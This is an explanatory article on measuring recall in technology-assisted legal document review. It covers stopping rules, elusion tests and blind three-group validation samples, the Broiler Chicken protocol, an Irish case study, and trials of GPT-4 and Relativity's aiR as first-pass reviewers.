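This can't rule out that every method used to build the collection missed the same type of document. Results from independently labelled collections are therefore more reassuring. One such collection in 2015 was Christman's set of Kaine emails, and the organisers saw similar results there.

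### What stored labels leave out

In the Total Recall Track, the same labels trained the software and scored it. A recall of 95% therefore means the software found 95% of the documents the original assessors had called responsive. When the organisers scored the baseline against the labels of each of the three other assessors, its recall at the declared stop fell to between 67% and 72%. Against their majority vote, it was 86%.

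The software may not have caused most of this drop, because an assessor's mistakes lower the measured recall of even a perfect search. The organisers suggested that such disagreements may also explain why nobody could beat the baseline, since errors in the labels would hide small improvements.

Recall in these simulations is also the share of responsive documents that the software shows the reviewer, not the share that the reviewer recognises as responsive. In Cormack and Grossman's later test on news articles, readers rejected many of the responsive documents that the software showed them. A simulation would not have included these rejections if it took its labels as true.

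The order in which a real reviewer reads documents can affect how they label them, but simulations miss this because they use stored labels. Cormack and Grossman expected live reviewers to do better with CAL than their simulation suggested, because similar documents would appear together and reviewers would learn early what a responsive document looks like. However, Roegiest and Cormack found that people became stricter when they read mostly top-ranked documents. Simulations can't show which effect is larger. They are better at comparing methods, because every method uses the same flawed labels.

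### Labelling a fixed sample

CAL still requires people to read every document they want to confirm, which becomes expensive when a collection holds hundreds of thousands of responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman developed scalable CAL (S-CAL) for such cases. The software moves down the ranking in increasingly large batches, but people label only a random sample from each.

Suppose a reviewer labels 20 documents from a batch of 500 and finds six responsive. Each labelled document represents 25, so the batch probably holds about 150 responsive documents. The software also uses the labels to retrain the ranking before it draws the next batch. Near the top of the ranking, batches are small and reviewers may label every document. Further down, each label counts for many documents, which is why the sample is called weighted.

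The batches eventually cover the whole ranking, so their estimates add up to an estimated total of responsive documents in the collection. If that total is 10,000 and an estimated 8,000 of them rank above a certain cutoff, estimated recall at that cutoff is 80%. The team can estimate recall this way for every possible cutoff and choose one without a separate sample.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, used 2,000 labels for S-CAL, and that number need not grow with the collection. The drawback is that nobody reads most of the documents the software selects, so S-CAL suits unfiltered TAR. Its recall curve is also an estimate subject to sampling error, and a few wrong labels far down the ranking could shift it considerably, much as in TREC's 2009 samples.

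The 2014 study and the Total Recall Track both predate today's large language models, so the baseline's success doesn't show how it would compare with those models. In their 2026 article, Cormack and Grossman found that S-CAL roughly matched a commercial generative AI tool on documents from one opioid case. That is some evidence that older methods remain competitive, though Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL themselves. The AI tool worked from written instructions rather than labels, so the result also doesn't show whether a neural network would learn a better ranking from the same labels.

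### When to stop reading

A team using CAL doesn't need a control set or a test of whether training is complete, as an article in the Ediscovery Bulletin (2016) points out. But the team still has to decide when to stop reading. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) distinguishes heuristic rules, which rely on patterns in the review so far, from certification rules, which give a formal statistical guarantee or estimate.

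The simplest heuristic is to stop when reviewers find few new responsive documents. On a graph of responsive documents found against documents read, the line usually rises steeply and then flattens at a bend called the knee. The knee method compares the slopes before and after this bend. If the first 1,000 documents contained 600 responsive ones and the next 500 contained 40, the yield has dropped from 60% to 8%, a ratio of 7.5. The usual rule is to stop once the ratio reaches about six, or a higher threshold if reviewers have found few responsive documents.

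In the 2016 track, an entry using the knee method stopped at an average recall of 95% on the Bush emails and 99% on the Illinois emails, but 80% on the tweets. The rule doesn't guarantee any level of recall. A low yield shows that few responsive documents remain near the top of the current ranking, but a group of responsive documents in unfamiliar language could still be ranked further down.

Other heuristics try to estimate how many relevant documents remain. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) proposed two rules based on statistical models from survey research and found that they hit a range of recall targets accurately and cut review costs substantially. In *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023) improved an existing rule by adding a text classifier that needs no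 extra labels. Their version beat several alternatives on medical, legal and news collections. These rules are more flexible than looking for a knee, but their accuracy depends on how well the model fits the collection.

A target sample gives a stronger assurance. Before the review, the team labels random documents until it finds ten responsive ones. It hides these ten from the software and continues the review until all ten have been found independently. At 70% recall, the chance of having found all ten is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3%. Cormack and Grossman, who proposed the rule, therefore claimed 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, calculated that ten documents support a claim of slightly over 74% recall with the same confidence.

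Lewis and colleagues show that recall falls short of the goal on average when a team uses such a sample less strictly, checking after every batch and stopping as soon as the review has found, say, 80% of the sample. This happens because the review stops the first time the estimate reaches the goal, even if it does so by chance. In their simplest example, every document is responsive and the goal is 50% recall. With a sample of ten, the review stops when it finds the fifth sampled document, and average recall at that point is about 45%. Teams that repeatedly sample the unreviewed set and stop after the first good result have the same problem.

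Another common method is to estimate the total number of responsive documents at the start and stop once the team has found a target share of that estimate. If the estimate from a sample is 1,200 but there are only 1,000, a team aiming for 90% will look for 1,080 documents and read the entire collection without finding that many.

Lewis and colleagues avoid the bias by fixing in advance how many of the sample documents the review must find. For a sample of r responsive documents, they choose this number, j, so that a review below the recall goal has at most a 5% chance of having found j of them. The table gives the numbers for a goal of 80%, along with the average recall when the review stops under this rule, which is j / (r + 1) by their formula.

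| Responsive documents in sample (r) | Must find before stopping (j) | Average recall at stop |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Every row gives the same guarantee of at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. The confidence refers to the procedure, so about one review in 20 could still fall short. A larger sample lets the team stop sooner without changing the guarantee.

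That saving can be large, because the last responsive documents take the most reviewing to find. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 161,000 news articles. On one difficult topic with 3% richness, the unluckiest of 100 samples of 14 responsive documents kept the review going until people had read almost everything, for a total of 152,324 documents. Of the sample sizes they tried, 129 responsive documents best limited the worst case on that topic, even though collecting that many would mean labelling about 4,300 random documents.

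Larger samples do not always reduce the total amount of labelling. On the topic of Algeria, only 0.24% of the articles were responsive, so finding each responsive article for the sample meant labelling about 410 others. All the responsive articles were found within the ranking's first 6,400 documents anyway, so the smallest sample was best. A sample of 21 usually required more labelling than one of 14, because the review still had to find every document in the sample. With a sample of 22, it could miss one.

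Lewis and colleagues treat recall above the goal as waste. They observe that a party that must produce 80% of its responsive documents isn't happier if its contractor gives the opponent 90%. The opponent would not consider the extra documents waste. A stopping rule can only show that a review has probably reached a goal that someone else chose.

The guarantee also assumes that the labels in the sample are correct. If someone mistakenly labels a lunch invitation responsive, the software will rank it near the bottom, and a rule that requires finding every sample document will keep people reading until they reach it. A few such mistakes do much less harm with a sample of 158, because the review can stop with 23 of those documents still unfound.

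## Samples that estimate what a live review missed

When a real review stops, the team has no stored labels for the documents it never read, so it usually checks a random sample of them. Lawyers call this an elusion test, a term that Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, credit to Roitblat. Elusion is the share of the unreviewed set that is responsive. The team multiplies it by the size of the set and uses the result to calculate recall:

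missed documents = size of unreviewed set × responsive documents in sample / sample size

recall = documents labelled responsive / (documents labelled responsive + missed documents)

Elusion by itself can be as misleading as accuracy. A review that rejects every document in a collection with 1% richness has an elusion of 1% but a recall of zero, as Grossman and Cormack point out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020). Lawyers made this mistake in a 2012 commentary, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), which called elusion below 5% reasonable because 95% of the discarded documents were irrelevant. At 5% elusion, a team that discards 800,000 documents has missed 40,000 relevant ones.

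### One review, two estimates of recall

Even a recall figure from an elusion test can be far too high. The formula assumes that reviewers made no mistakes in labelling documents responsive or not responsive, as the consultant Douglas Forrest explains in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually want more thorough checks, but anyone can confirm his point with arithmetic.

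Suppose a team uses continuous active learning on 1,000,000 documents. Reviewers label 60,000 responsive and 140,000 not responsive, and nobody reads the other 800,000. An expert then checks a random sample from each group.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled responsive | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Labelled not responsive | 140,000 | 500 | 50 | 14,000 |
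| Unread | 800,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 510 | 72,000 |

The elusion test uses only the sample of unread documents. It adds the estimated 4,000 misses to the 60,000 documents that reviewers labelled responsive:

recall = 60,000 / 64,000 = 94%

Using all three samples, the review found 54,000 of 72,000 responsive documents:

recall = 54,000 / 72,000 = 75%

Most of the difference comes from responsive documents that reviewers read and rejected. Correcting only for these 14,000 documents would lower estimated recall from 94% to 77%, while correcting only for the 6,000 wrongly labelled responsive would lower it to 93%. A sample of the unreviewed set can include the 4,000 responsive documents that the software left unread, but not the 14,000 that reviewers had already read.

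The gap can be larger. In a 2026 review described by ACEDS, an elusion test put recall at 100%, while an expert's sample of the whole collection put it at 64%.

### What a sample of 2,000 can show

These estimates also depend on which documents happen to be in the samples. Ten responsive documents in a sample of 2,000 is a rate of 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%. For 800,000 unread documents, that means roughly 1,900 to 7,400 missed responsive documents. Recall calculated with the elusion formula would be between 89% and 97%.

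That interval doesn't include 75%, even though the team drew its sample correctly. A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for mistakes in labels that nobody checked. When the calculation includes all three groups and their sampling errors, the interval for recall is roughly 70% to 80%. The biggest source of uncertainty is the group that reviewers rejected, where finding 50 responsive documents in a sample of 500 could mean from about 10,500 to 18,200 missed documents.

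Finding no responsive documents in a sample doesn't mean the unreviewed set contains none. If a share p of that set is responsive, the chance that a random sample of 2,000 contains no responsive documents is (1 − p)^2000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a random sample of n contains no responsive documents, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n. Here the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which allows up to about 1,200 responsive documents among the 800,000 unreviewed documents.

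Whether 1,200 misses matter depends on how many responsive documents the team found. If it found 60,000, the misses would lower recall by about two percentage points. If it found only 1,000, recall could be as low as 45%.

Grossman and Cormack calculate an upper limit of 0.23% for a sample of 1,600 with no responsive documents, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. Their limit is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

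Lawyers often ask for a sample with "95% confidence and a 2% margin of error", as the plaintiffs did in *City of Rockford*. This takes about 2,400 documents. The margin applies to the share of the sampled set that is responsive, not to recall, and it assumes the worst case, in which half of the set is responsive. For the 800,000 documents in the example, a 2% margin is 16,000 documents, four times the number of misses. The real margin is much narrower when responsive documents are rare, but it can still be wide compared with the number of misses. In the example, the true number of misses could be anywhere from less than half the estimate to nearly twice the estimate.

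### Why low richness requires larger samples

One way to estimate recall is to draw a single random sample from the whole collection, have an expert label it, and see what share of the responsive documents in it the review had found. Only the responsive documents in the sample help to measure recall. If there are r of them, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / r)

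Estimating a recall of about 75% to within five percentage points requires a sample with 288 responsive documents. The number of documents the expert must read to find them depends on richness, as the table shows for a very large collection.

| Richness | Sample for ±10 points | Sample for ±5 points | Sample for ±2 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 720 | 2,900 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 7,200 | 29,000 | 180,000 |
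| 0.3% | 24,000 | 96,000 | 600,000 |

Some requests in the 2009 TREC exercise had a richness of 0.3%. At that level, a precise estimate of recall would require reading more documents than people read in many TAR reviews. The margin of error can be wide even when richness is moderate. In the opioid documents that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed in 2026, the expert's sample of 1,000 contained only 73 responsive documents, so the estimated recall of 64% had an interval of 52% to 75%.

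Sampling each group separately reduces the margin of error because the team can take more documents from the groups where responsive ones are common. In the worked example, separate samples totalling 3,000 documents give a margin of just under five percentage points, compared with nearly six for a single random sample of the same size.

But sampling by group still gives imprecise estimates when very few of the unread documents are responsive. Suppose the same million documents contained a tenth as many responsive ones, with 5,400 found, 1,400 wrongly rejected and 400 unread. A sample of 2,000 unread documents would contain one responsive document on average, with about a 37% chance of containing none. If it did contain one, the 95% interval for the number of responsive documents in the unread set would run from about 10 to 2,200. Recall could then be anywhere from 60% to 79%, even if the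 team knew exactly how many responsive documents it had found and wrongly rejected.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The worked example follows a procedure from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, an American lawsuit over the price of chicken. Gilbert, a federal magistrate judge, issued the 2018 order containing the procedure with Grossman, the special master appointed by the court to help manage discovery. A party that believed it had found substantially all the responsive documents had to test its review before treating the work as finished.

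Under the order, a party that uses TAR draws random samples of 500 documents its reviewers labelled responsive, 500 they labelled not responsive, and 2,000 the software excluded. It mixes the 3,000 documents and gives them to a subject-matter expert, who must not know which group a document came from or how anyone labelled it. The expert can be a lawyer who worked on the original review. The party then scales up the results for each group, as in the table above.

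A party that reviews everything manually takes the same test. It has no unread group, so it draws 500 documents from those its reviewers accepted and 2,500 from those they rejected. A manual reviewer can reject a responsive document, just as software can rank one too low, and recall is calculated the same way in either case. Testing manual review nevertheless departed from common practice. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), vendors and commentators had encouraged the idea that TAR needs validation but keyword filtering and manual review do not.

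The opposing side receives the recall estimate, a list showing the expert's decision on each of the 3,000 documents, and copies of any non-privileged responsive documents in the sample that the party had not already handed over. The two sides then discuss whether the review is complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to reconsider.

The order gives recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but doesn't make that range a pass mark. A review with lower recall may be adequate if the missed documents are marginal or repeat what the other side already has, and higher recall may not be enough if the review missed something new and important. Gilbert therefore has the parties look at the missed documents as well as the recall estimate.

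### Why the expert must not know the groups

Mixing the samples together prevents deliberate cheating. It also means that a strict or lenient expert applies the same standard to the documents the review found and those it missed, so much of the effect of that strictness or leniency cancels out.

Suppose the expert in the worked example is stricter and marks only half as many documents in each group as responsive. The samples then contain 225, 25 and 5 responsive documents instead of 450, 50 and 10. The estimated totals fall to 27,000, 7,000 and 2,000, but recall is still 75%. In an elusion test, the same strictness would halve the estimated misses without changing the 60,000 documents counted as found, so recall would rise from 94% to 97%.

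The cancellation is rarely this exact. Documents that a review misses are often borderline, so a strict expert would probably reject a larger share of them than of the documents the review found, which would raise estimated recall a little. The expert also works for the party whose review is being tested. The other side receives the missed documents the expert accepted but not those the expert rejected, so it can't easily tell whether the expert read the request too narrowly.

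Random mistakes don't cancel out in this way, and they distort the estimate most in the unread group. If the expert wrongly marked 1% of that sample as responsive, estimated misses would rise by about 8,000 and recall would fall from 75% to about 68%. The expert could catch many such mistakes by reading the documents that count against the review more carefully, but would also need to recheck some documents from every other group to keep to the rule that all groups get the same treatment.

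### Both tests on the same reviews

A lawsuit in Ireland let researchers compare elusion tests with fuller samples on real documents. The administrators of a failed insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion and had to search more than 300 million documents. They wanted to use Grossman and Cormack's CAL software and first tested it against a leading commercial TAR tool, on a budget of about €3 million. The reviewers were experienced barristers paid at commercial rates, so they resembled a professional review team more closely than the volunteers in many earlier experiments did.

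*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran and colleagues, 2024) compared Grossman and Cormack's process with a commercial one. Grossman and Cormack's process did better on recall, precision, effort and cost per relevant document, according to the abstract in *Three New TAR Articles from Grossman, Cormack & Grant Thornton Ireland* (Austin, 2024). Grossman and Cormack co-wrote the comparison, so they had an interest in that result.

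The study also compared two ways of measuring the commercial tool's recall. ACEDS lists five cases, from reviews of a set of 169,000 documents, in which the elusion test gave a much higher figure than a sample covering all the groups:

| Recall from full sample | Recall from elusion test | Difference in points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 94% | 29 |
| 69% | 89% | 20 |
| 24% | 40% | 16 |
| 42% | 67% | 25 |
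| 55% | 91% | 36 |

A team that relied on the elusion test would have thought three of these five reviews had found around 90% of the responsive documents. Estimates from the fuller samples were between 55% and 69%.

Harbison and colleagues, writing about the same project, go beyond these five cases and give results for all ten broad categories of documents that the barristers reviewed. For each category, they ran the elusion test twice, once with the original pair of reviewers and once with a different pair. They had the time and money for full samples in only six categories.

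| Category | Full sample | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, different reviewers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | – | 92% | 96% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | – | 98% | 100% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 8 | – | 51% | 53% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |
| 10 | – | 89% | 15% |

The elusion figures in Forrest's list match the original reviewers' figures for categories 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. His list omits category 4, where the elusion test gave lower recall than the full sample, 40% against 54%. Some full-sample figures differ between the two publications. Recall for category 3 appears to be 69% in one and 88% in the other, which would shrink the gap between the elusion and full-sample figures from 20 points to one. Elusion tests in this project usually, but not always, overstated recall, and the size of the error depends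 partly on how the researchers calculated the full-sample estimate.

Their method also differed slightly from the *Broiler Chicken* protocol. They included responsive documents that Grossman and Cormack's software had found in the same collection when they calculated the commercial tool's recall, and few ordinary reviews have a second search to compare with.

### Why the elusion tests disagreed

Two pairs of barristers labeled the same unread documents in each category. In category 10, one pair's labels gave an estimated recall of 89% and the other's gave 15%. In category 9, the estimates were 91% and 40%. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, but Harbison and colleagues attribute most of it to how people label an elusion sample.

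They argue that reviewers apply a stricter standard in an elusion test than in the main review, perhaps without realising it, because reviewers know that every responsive document they find will lower the recall estimate. Category 6 had an ambiguous definition, which made it easy to justify rejecting almost everything. Both elusion tests gave nearly perfect recall for that category, even though reviewers had trouble throughout the project applying its definition consistently.

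If reviewers were mainly protecting their own work, a different pair of reviewers should have found more misses and so reported lower recall. That happened in only three of the ten categories, and in six the different reviewers reported higher recall. The cause may therefore be something other than self-protection, such as knowing that the software has already judged every document in the sample to be unimportant. Roegiest and Cormack's laboratory study suggests the opposite bias, because people were more willing to accept documents shown among random ones than among top-ranked ones. The direction of the bias may depend on what reviewers know about the sample and what they think the result is for.

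Inconsistent labels during the main review can also distort an elusion test. In one category, four barristers worked through similar batches from the same ranking. By the thirty-fifth batch, they were marking 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of the documents relevant. The barrister at 100% had developed a much broader idea of relevance than the others. An elusion test would count every document that barrister marked relevant as found.

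The researchers had tried to catch such problems by giving each barrister 10% of a partner's documents. This showed when two reviewers' labels were diverging but didn't prevent it. Solicitors who knew the case well also checked some of the shared documents, and they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. On category 5, for example, the two barristers gave the same label 74% of the time, while the solicitors agreed with them 72% and 69% of the time. An expert's blind review judges all the groups by one standard, but another expert might have applied a different one.

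### What a recall of 70% means

Grossman and Cormack attribute the 70% to 80% range in the *Broiler Chicken* order to this disagreement. They expect even a careful manual review to score only about 70% recall against an independent expert's labels, close to Voorhees's practical limit of 65%. The 75% in the worked example could therefore be about as good as people can do.

A party that measures recall with its own reviewers' labels can reach 70% with a much less complete production than it would need if the labels were independent. Grossman and Cormack imagine changing 30% of an expert's responsive labels to not responsive. The altered labels have 70% recall when scored against the expert's original labels, but at most 70% × 70%, or 49%, when scored against someone else's.

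Their chapter proposes a more direct test, in which two equally qualified teams label the same validation sample. One team's labels serve as the standard for scoring both the other team and the original review. If the review scores at least as well as the second team, it has done as well as careful manual review would have. Nobody had used this method when they proposed it. It costs more, but it would replace an arbitrary target with a measured one, and the same disagreements about what is responsive would affect both scores.

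In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) developed a related idea in the Irish case. They argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels behind it are independent of the review, and that it is most useful for comparing methods. In many lawsuits, review teams use the same decisions to train the software, determine when to stop the review and measure its success. The paper describes two ways to build blind assessments into the TAR process, so that a team can compare its TAR results with what an exhaustive manual review would have achieved.

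Collecting those labels during the review gives reviewers no reason to treat the test documents differently, as long as they can't tell which ones will later count in the test. In their 2026 article, Cormack and Grossman cite the Irish work as an earlier case in which software agreed more closely with an expert than the reviewers who had trained it did. Without labels from outside the review, nobody could detect this, because every disagreement between the software and the reviewers would count as the software's mistake.

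### When an elusion test is enough

An elusion test is still useful for checking whether the software left many responsive documents unread. If the sample contains a type of document the team hadn't seen before, the team can use it to train the software further and continue the review.

The elusion test can also give a reasonable estimate of recall if reviewers label documents reliably. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example had been right about 97% of the documents they accepted and had wrongly rejected only 1% of the others they read. The three-group estimate would then be about 92%, close to the elusion test's 94%. But the team can only know that its reviewers are this accurate by checking their labels, which the elusion test does not do.

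The test suits unfiltered TAR better because the software makes the final decision on most documents, so there is no large group that reviewers have read and rejected. A sample of the documents the software selected and another of those it excluded can cover nearly the whole collection, apart from the training documents.

Testing the other two groups as well as the unreviewed set adds little to the cost of a review, though cost is the main argument against it. At 50 documents an hour, reading a sample of 2,000 takes 40 hours, and adding 500 documents from each of the other two groups takes 20 more. In the worked example, reviewers had already spent about 4,000 hours reading 200,000 documents, so another 20 hours is worth spending to learn that 14,000 misses were in a group nobody had checked. An expert's time is more expensive than a first-pass reviewer's, but the difference would have to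 be enormous to make the extra sampling not worthwhile.

The argument is stronger in small cases. If a team has read only 5,000 documents, a validation sample of 3,000 would add 60% to the reading. The *Broiler Chicken* order lets a party ask for smaller samples if the standard ones would be too burdensome. A small sample from every group gives a less precise estimate, but it can still reveal a serious problem with the reviewers' labels, which a larger sample of only unread documents would not.

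### Documents lost before the review began

Even the *Broiler Chicken* test covers only documents that remain after the parties have applied search terms and other filters. The order assumes the collection is already adequate. It lets the requesting party ask for certain people's email to go into TAR without search terms, but responsive documents that filters remove elsewhere don't count as misses.

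When a review has several stages, its overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage, provided that each stage is measured on the documents it received. If search terms keep 50% of the responsive documents and the review then finds 70% of those, the result is:

overall recall = 50% × 70% = 35%

The party could truthfully report 70% recall for its TAR review, although nearly two thirds of the responsive documents never reached the other side.

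Forrest calls 50% recall a generous estimate for search terms. Results from TREC's Legal Track, which Grossman and Cormack summarise, mostly support him. Average recall was 57% over 43 topics in 2006, but 22% over 50 topics in 2007 and 24% over 45 topics in 2008. These averages come from mock requests, and a carefully tested set of terms in a real case could do better.

Losses add up even when every stage works fairly well. Grossman and Cormack give an example in which search terms, TAR and the people who check its selections each have 85% recall. Used in sequence, the three stages find 61% of the responsive documents. Without the search terms, the other two would find 72%. Grossman and Cormack therefore advise against filtering by keyword before TAR unless cost or technical limits require it, in which case they recommend very broad terms.

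To measure these losses, their model protocol adds a fourth sample of 1,600 documents that the search terms excluded. The other three samples are 400 documents that reviewers accepted, 400 that they rejected and 1,600 that TAR excluded. When a review combines several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues likewise recommend a single validation sample across the full collection.

The fourth sample can reveal a badly chosen set of search terms, but like any random sample, it can miss rare documents. If the terms removed four million documents and a sample of 1,600 contains no responsive ones, the team can be confident only that it lost fewer than about 9,200. Grossman and Cormack therefore suggest also searching the excluded documents for anything new or important. Blair and Maron did something similar when random samples of the San Francisco collection turned up nothing. Targeted searches can't give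 an unbiased recall estimate, but they can find a few decisive emails that the random sample would almost certainly miss.

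## Trials of generative AI as the reviewer

A validation sample works the same way whether a person, a ranking program or a language model labeled the documents, so researchers could test generative AI with familiar measures as soon as lawyers began using it. In the three main published trials, language models found between 84% and 96% of the responsive documents. Two of these trials also measured a human team's recall, and in both the model's recall was higher. It is harder to tell whether language models are better than earlier software, because the trials differ in who made the final decision on each document and whose labels counted as correct.

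### From a review protocol to a label

First-pass reviewers usually work from a review protocol, in which senior lawyers explain the case, list the important people and terms, and define what is responsive. It can run from a few pages to dozens. In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Omrani, Yang and colleagues tested whether a language model could work from the same instructions. They copied the useful parts of a protocol into a fixed template and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4 with one document at a time. They left out the sections on privilege and personal data. People can easily skip instructions that don't apply, but extra text would probably have made the model's labels worse.

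The template asked the model to first quote passages that might make the document responsive, then give reasons for and against, and only then assign a score. A score of 1 meant not responsive, 2 borderline, 3 responsive and 4 very responsive, with 0 for documents that gave too little information. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so a score that comes last can draw on the quotations and reasons, though it may not do so faithfully. The quotations are easier to check than the reasons, because software can search the document for the quoted words.

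Lawyers then try the instructions on small samples and revise them. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that whoever writes the instructions neither label nor see the test sample, since that person could otherwise tailor the instructions to it. A good result applies only to the combination of instructions, model and documents tested, so the team may need a new test if any of these changes. Two runs can differ slightly even when nothing has changed, but Ahmadia and colleagues say that a model set to always choose its most likely output is still more consistent than a human team.

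Detailed instructions may matter more for a model than for people. Webber's high-school students did about as well with one sentence of instructions as with five pages. Omrani and colleagues cite a pilot study by researchers from eleven institutions, in which a model worked from the short topic descriptions typical of search experiments and its labels agreed only modestly with human ones (kappa 0.26). Differences in the models and documents used could also explain that modest agreement.

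### GPT-4 in a live lawsuit

Omrani and colleagues tested GPT-4 on documents from an ongoing lawsuit. Contract lawyers had already labelled 118,534 of the 133,638 documents in the collection. GPT-4 was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers ran it on a sample of 3,345. The senior lawyers on the case then labelled 547 of the sampled documents to provide the reference standard. The researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model that came out during the study.

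| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-pass reviewers | 55% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4 reached 96% recall partly by accepting many documents. The researchers counted borderline scores as responsive, and the published counts imply that GPT-4 would have labelled about 72% of the collection responsive, compared with about 45% by the senior lawyers' standard. Accepting every document would have given 100% recall at 45% precision, so GPT-4's 60% precision is less impressive than it first looks. The first-pass reviewers accepted only 27%.

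Most of the gap in recall comes from an estimated 55,000 documents that the first-pass reviewers rejected and GPT-4 accepted. The senior lawyers read a sample of 90 and accepted 38, so each document in the sample represented about 610. Given the sampling error in this group alone, the first-pass reviewers' recall could have been from about 49% to 61%, still far below GPT-4's.

The senior lawyers could see both the first-pass labels and GPT-4's output when they made their decisions. This is how senior lawyers work in practice, but it means the reference standard was not independent of either. They don't seem to have simply deferred to the model. They sided with GPT-4 on 98 of the 212 sampled documents where it disagreed with the first-pass reviewers, and with the reviewers on the other 114.

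GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage in the test because it had only the initial protocol, while the contract lawyers learned about the case as they worked. Omrani and colleagues caution that first-pass reviews don't always have such low recall, and that later quality checks in this case went beyond the first-pass labels. Seven of the eleven authors worked for Relativity, which was developing a product from this research, and the other four worked for Redgrave Data, a consultancy.

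### A closed investigation and 1,600 documents

Relativity's commercial tool, aiR for Review, scores documents on almost the same scale. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested it on documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. They are from Redgrave LLP, a law firm that specialises in discovery and information law. The version they tested ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

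The team revised the AI's instructions after testing it on small batches of documents. In the first batch of 50, the AI and the original reviewers disagreed about six documents, and two lawyers who had managed the original review sided with the AI on five. But the AI was relying too much on certain industry terms, so the team added a warning that these terms alone did not make a document responsive. In the next batch of 50, the AI and the reviewers disagreed about ten documents, and the AI was right about four. The team corrected the AI's reliance on one more keyword and then ran it on a sample of 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files.

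The two lawyers divided the 1,600 documents between them and relabelled them all to create the reference standard. They had instructions not to defer to the AI's labels or the earlier ones, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding both sets of labels.

| AI's label | Documents | Responsive, according to the lawyers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
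| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

With the borderline documents left out, the AI had 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. Counting them as responsive raised recall to 96.2% but lowered precision to 58.4%. If reviewers had read the 384 borderline and error documents, 24% of the sample, and made no mistakes, recall would have been about 98% and precision 87%.

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues write that the AI found responsive documents about as well as the attorney reviewers and produced fewer false positives. Their results table includes scores only for the AI, so a reader can't check the comparison. Richness was also unusually high, at 35%. With the same error rates in a collection with 7% richness, the AI's precision would have been about 45%.

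The tool did less well at sorting documents by issue. It disagreed with the original reviewers about at least one of ten issue tags on 380 documents. The lawyers sided fully with the tool on 44% of these, fully with the reviewers on 33%, and partly with each on the rest. One issue covered only the year 2023. The tool found every document the lawyers accepted under that issue, but only 18% of its selections were right, because it read each document's text without the date field. For another issue, the counts imply 89% recall and 64% precision, though the article roughly swaps the two figures.

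The team also planned to test 200 workpapers, a type of form common in the client's industry, but gave up after trying a small sample. Separate cover pages explained what the forms were, and the tool could not read a form together with its cover page. It also missed links to supporting documents, and the extracted text did not show which boxes were ticked. Before these tests, the team had set aside about 6% of the documents because they had no text, too little or too much.

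Some of these problems come from how the tool prepared documents, and others may come from its use of a model that is now old. More capable models have come out since, many of which can read images as well as text, but the tool would still need to give them the cover page.

### Eighteen hours against 1,123

In June 2026, Redgrave LLP published a second study, a working paper by Robert Keeling, Ray Mangum, Eli Nelson and Kevin Reiss. It compared aiR with a human team on 45,004 documents from the drug company Mallinckrodt, taken from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs, so an email about opioid sales could easily be non-responsive. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that the researchers wanted a task that required legal judgement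 and not just recognising a topic.

Mangum took about 18 hours and 43 versions to write the AI's instructions, according to Robinson (2026), in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*. The tool then labelled the whole collection in one pass. For the human review, 24 reviewers from Cimplifi spent about 1,123 hours over seven business days reading 34,409 documents, in an order chosen by Relativity's active learning software. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to work differently from usual.

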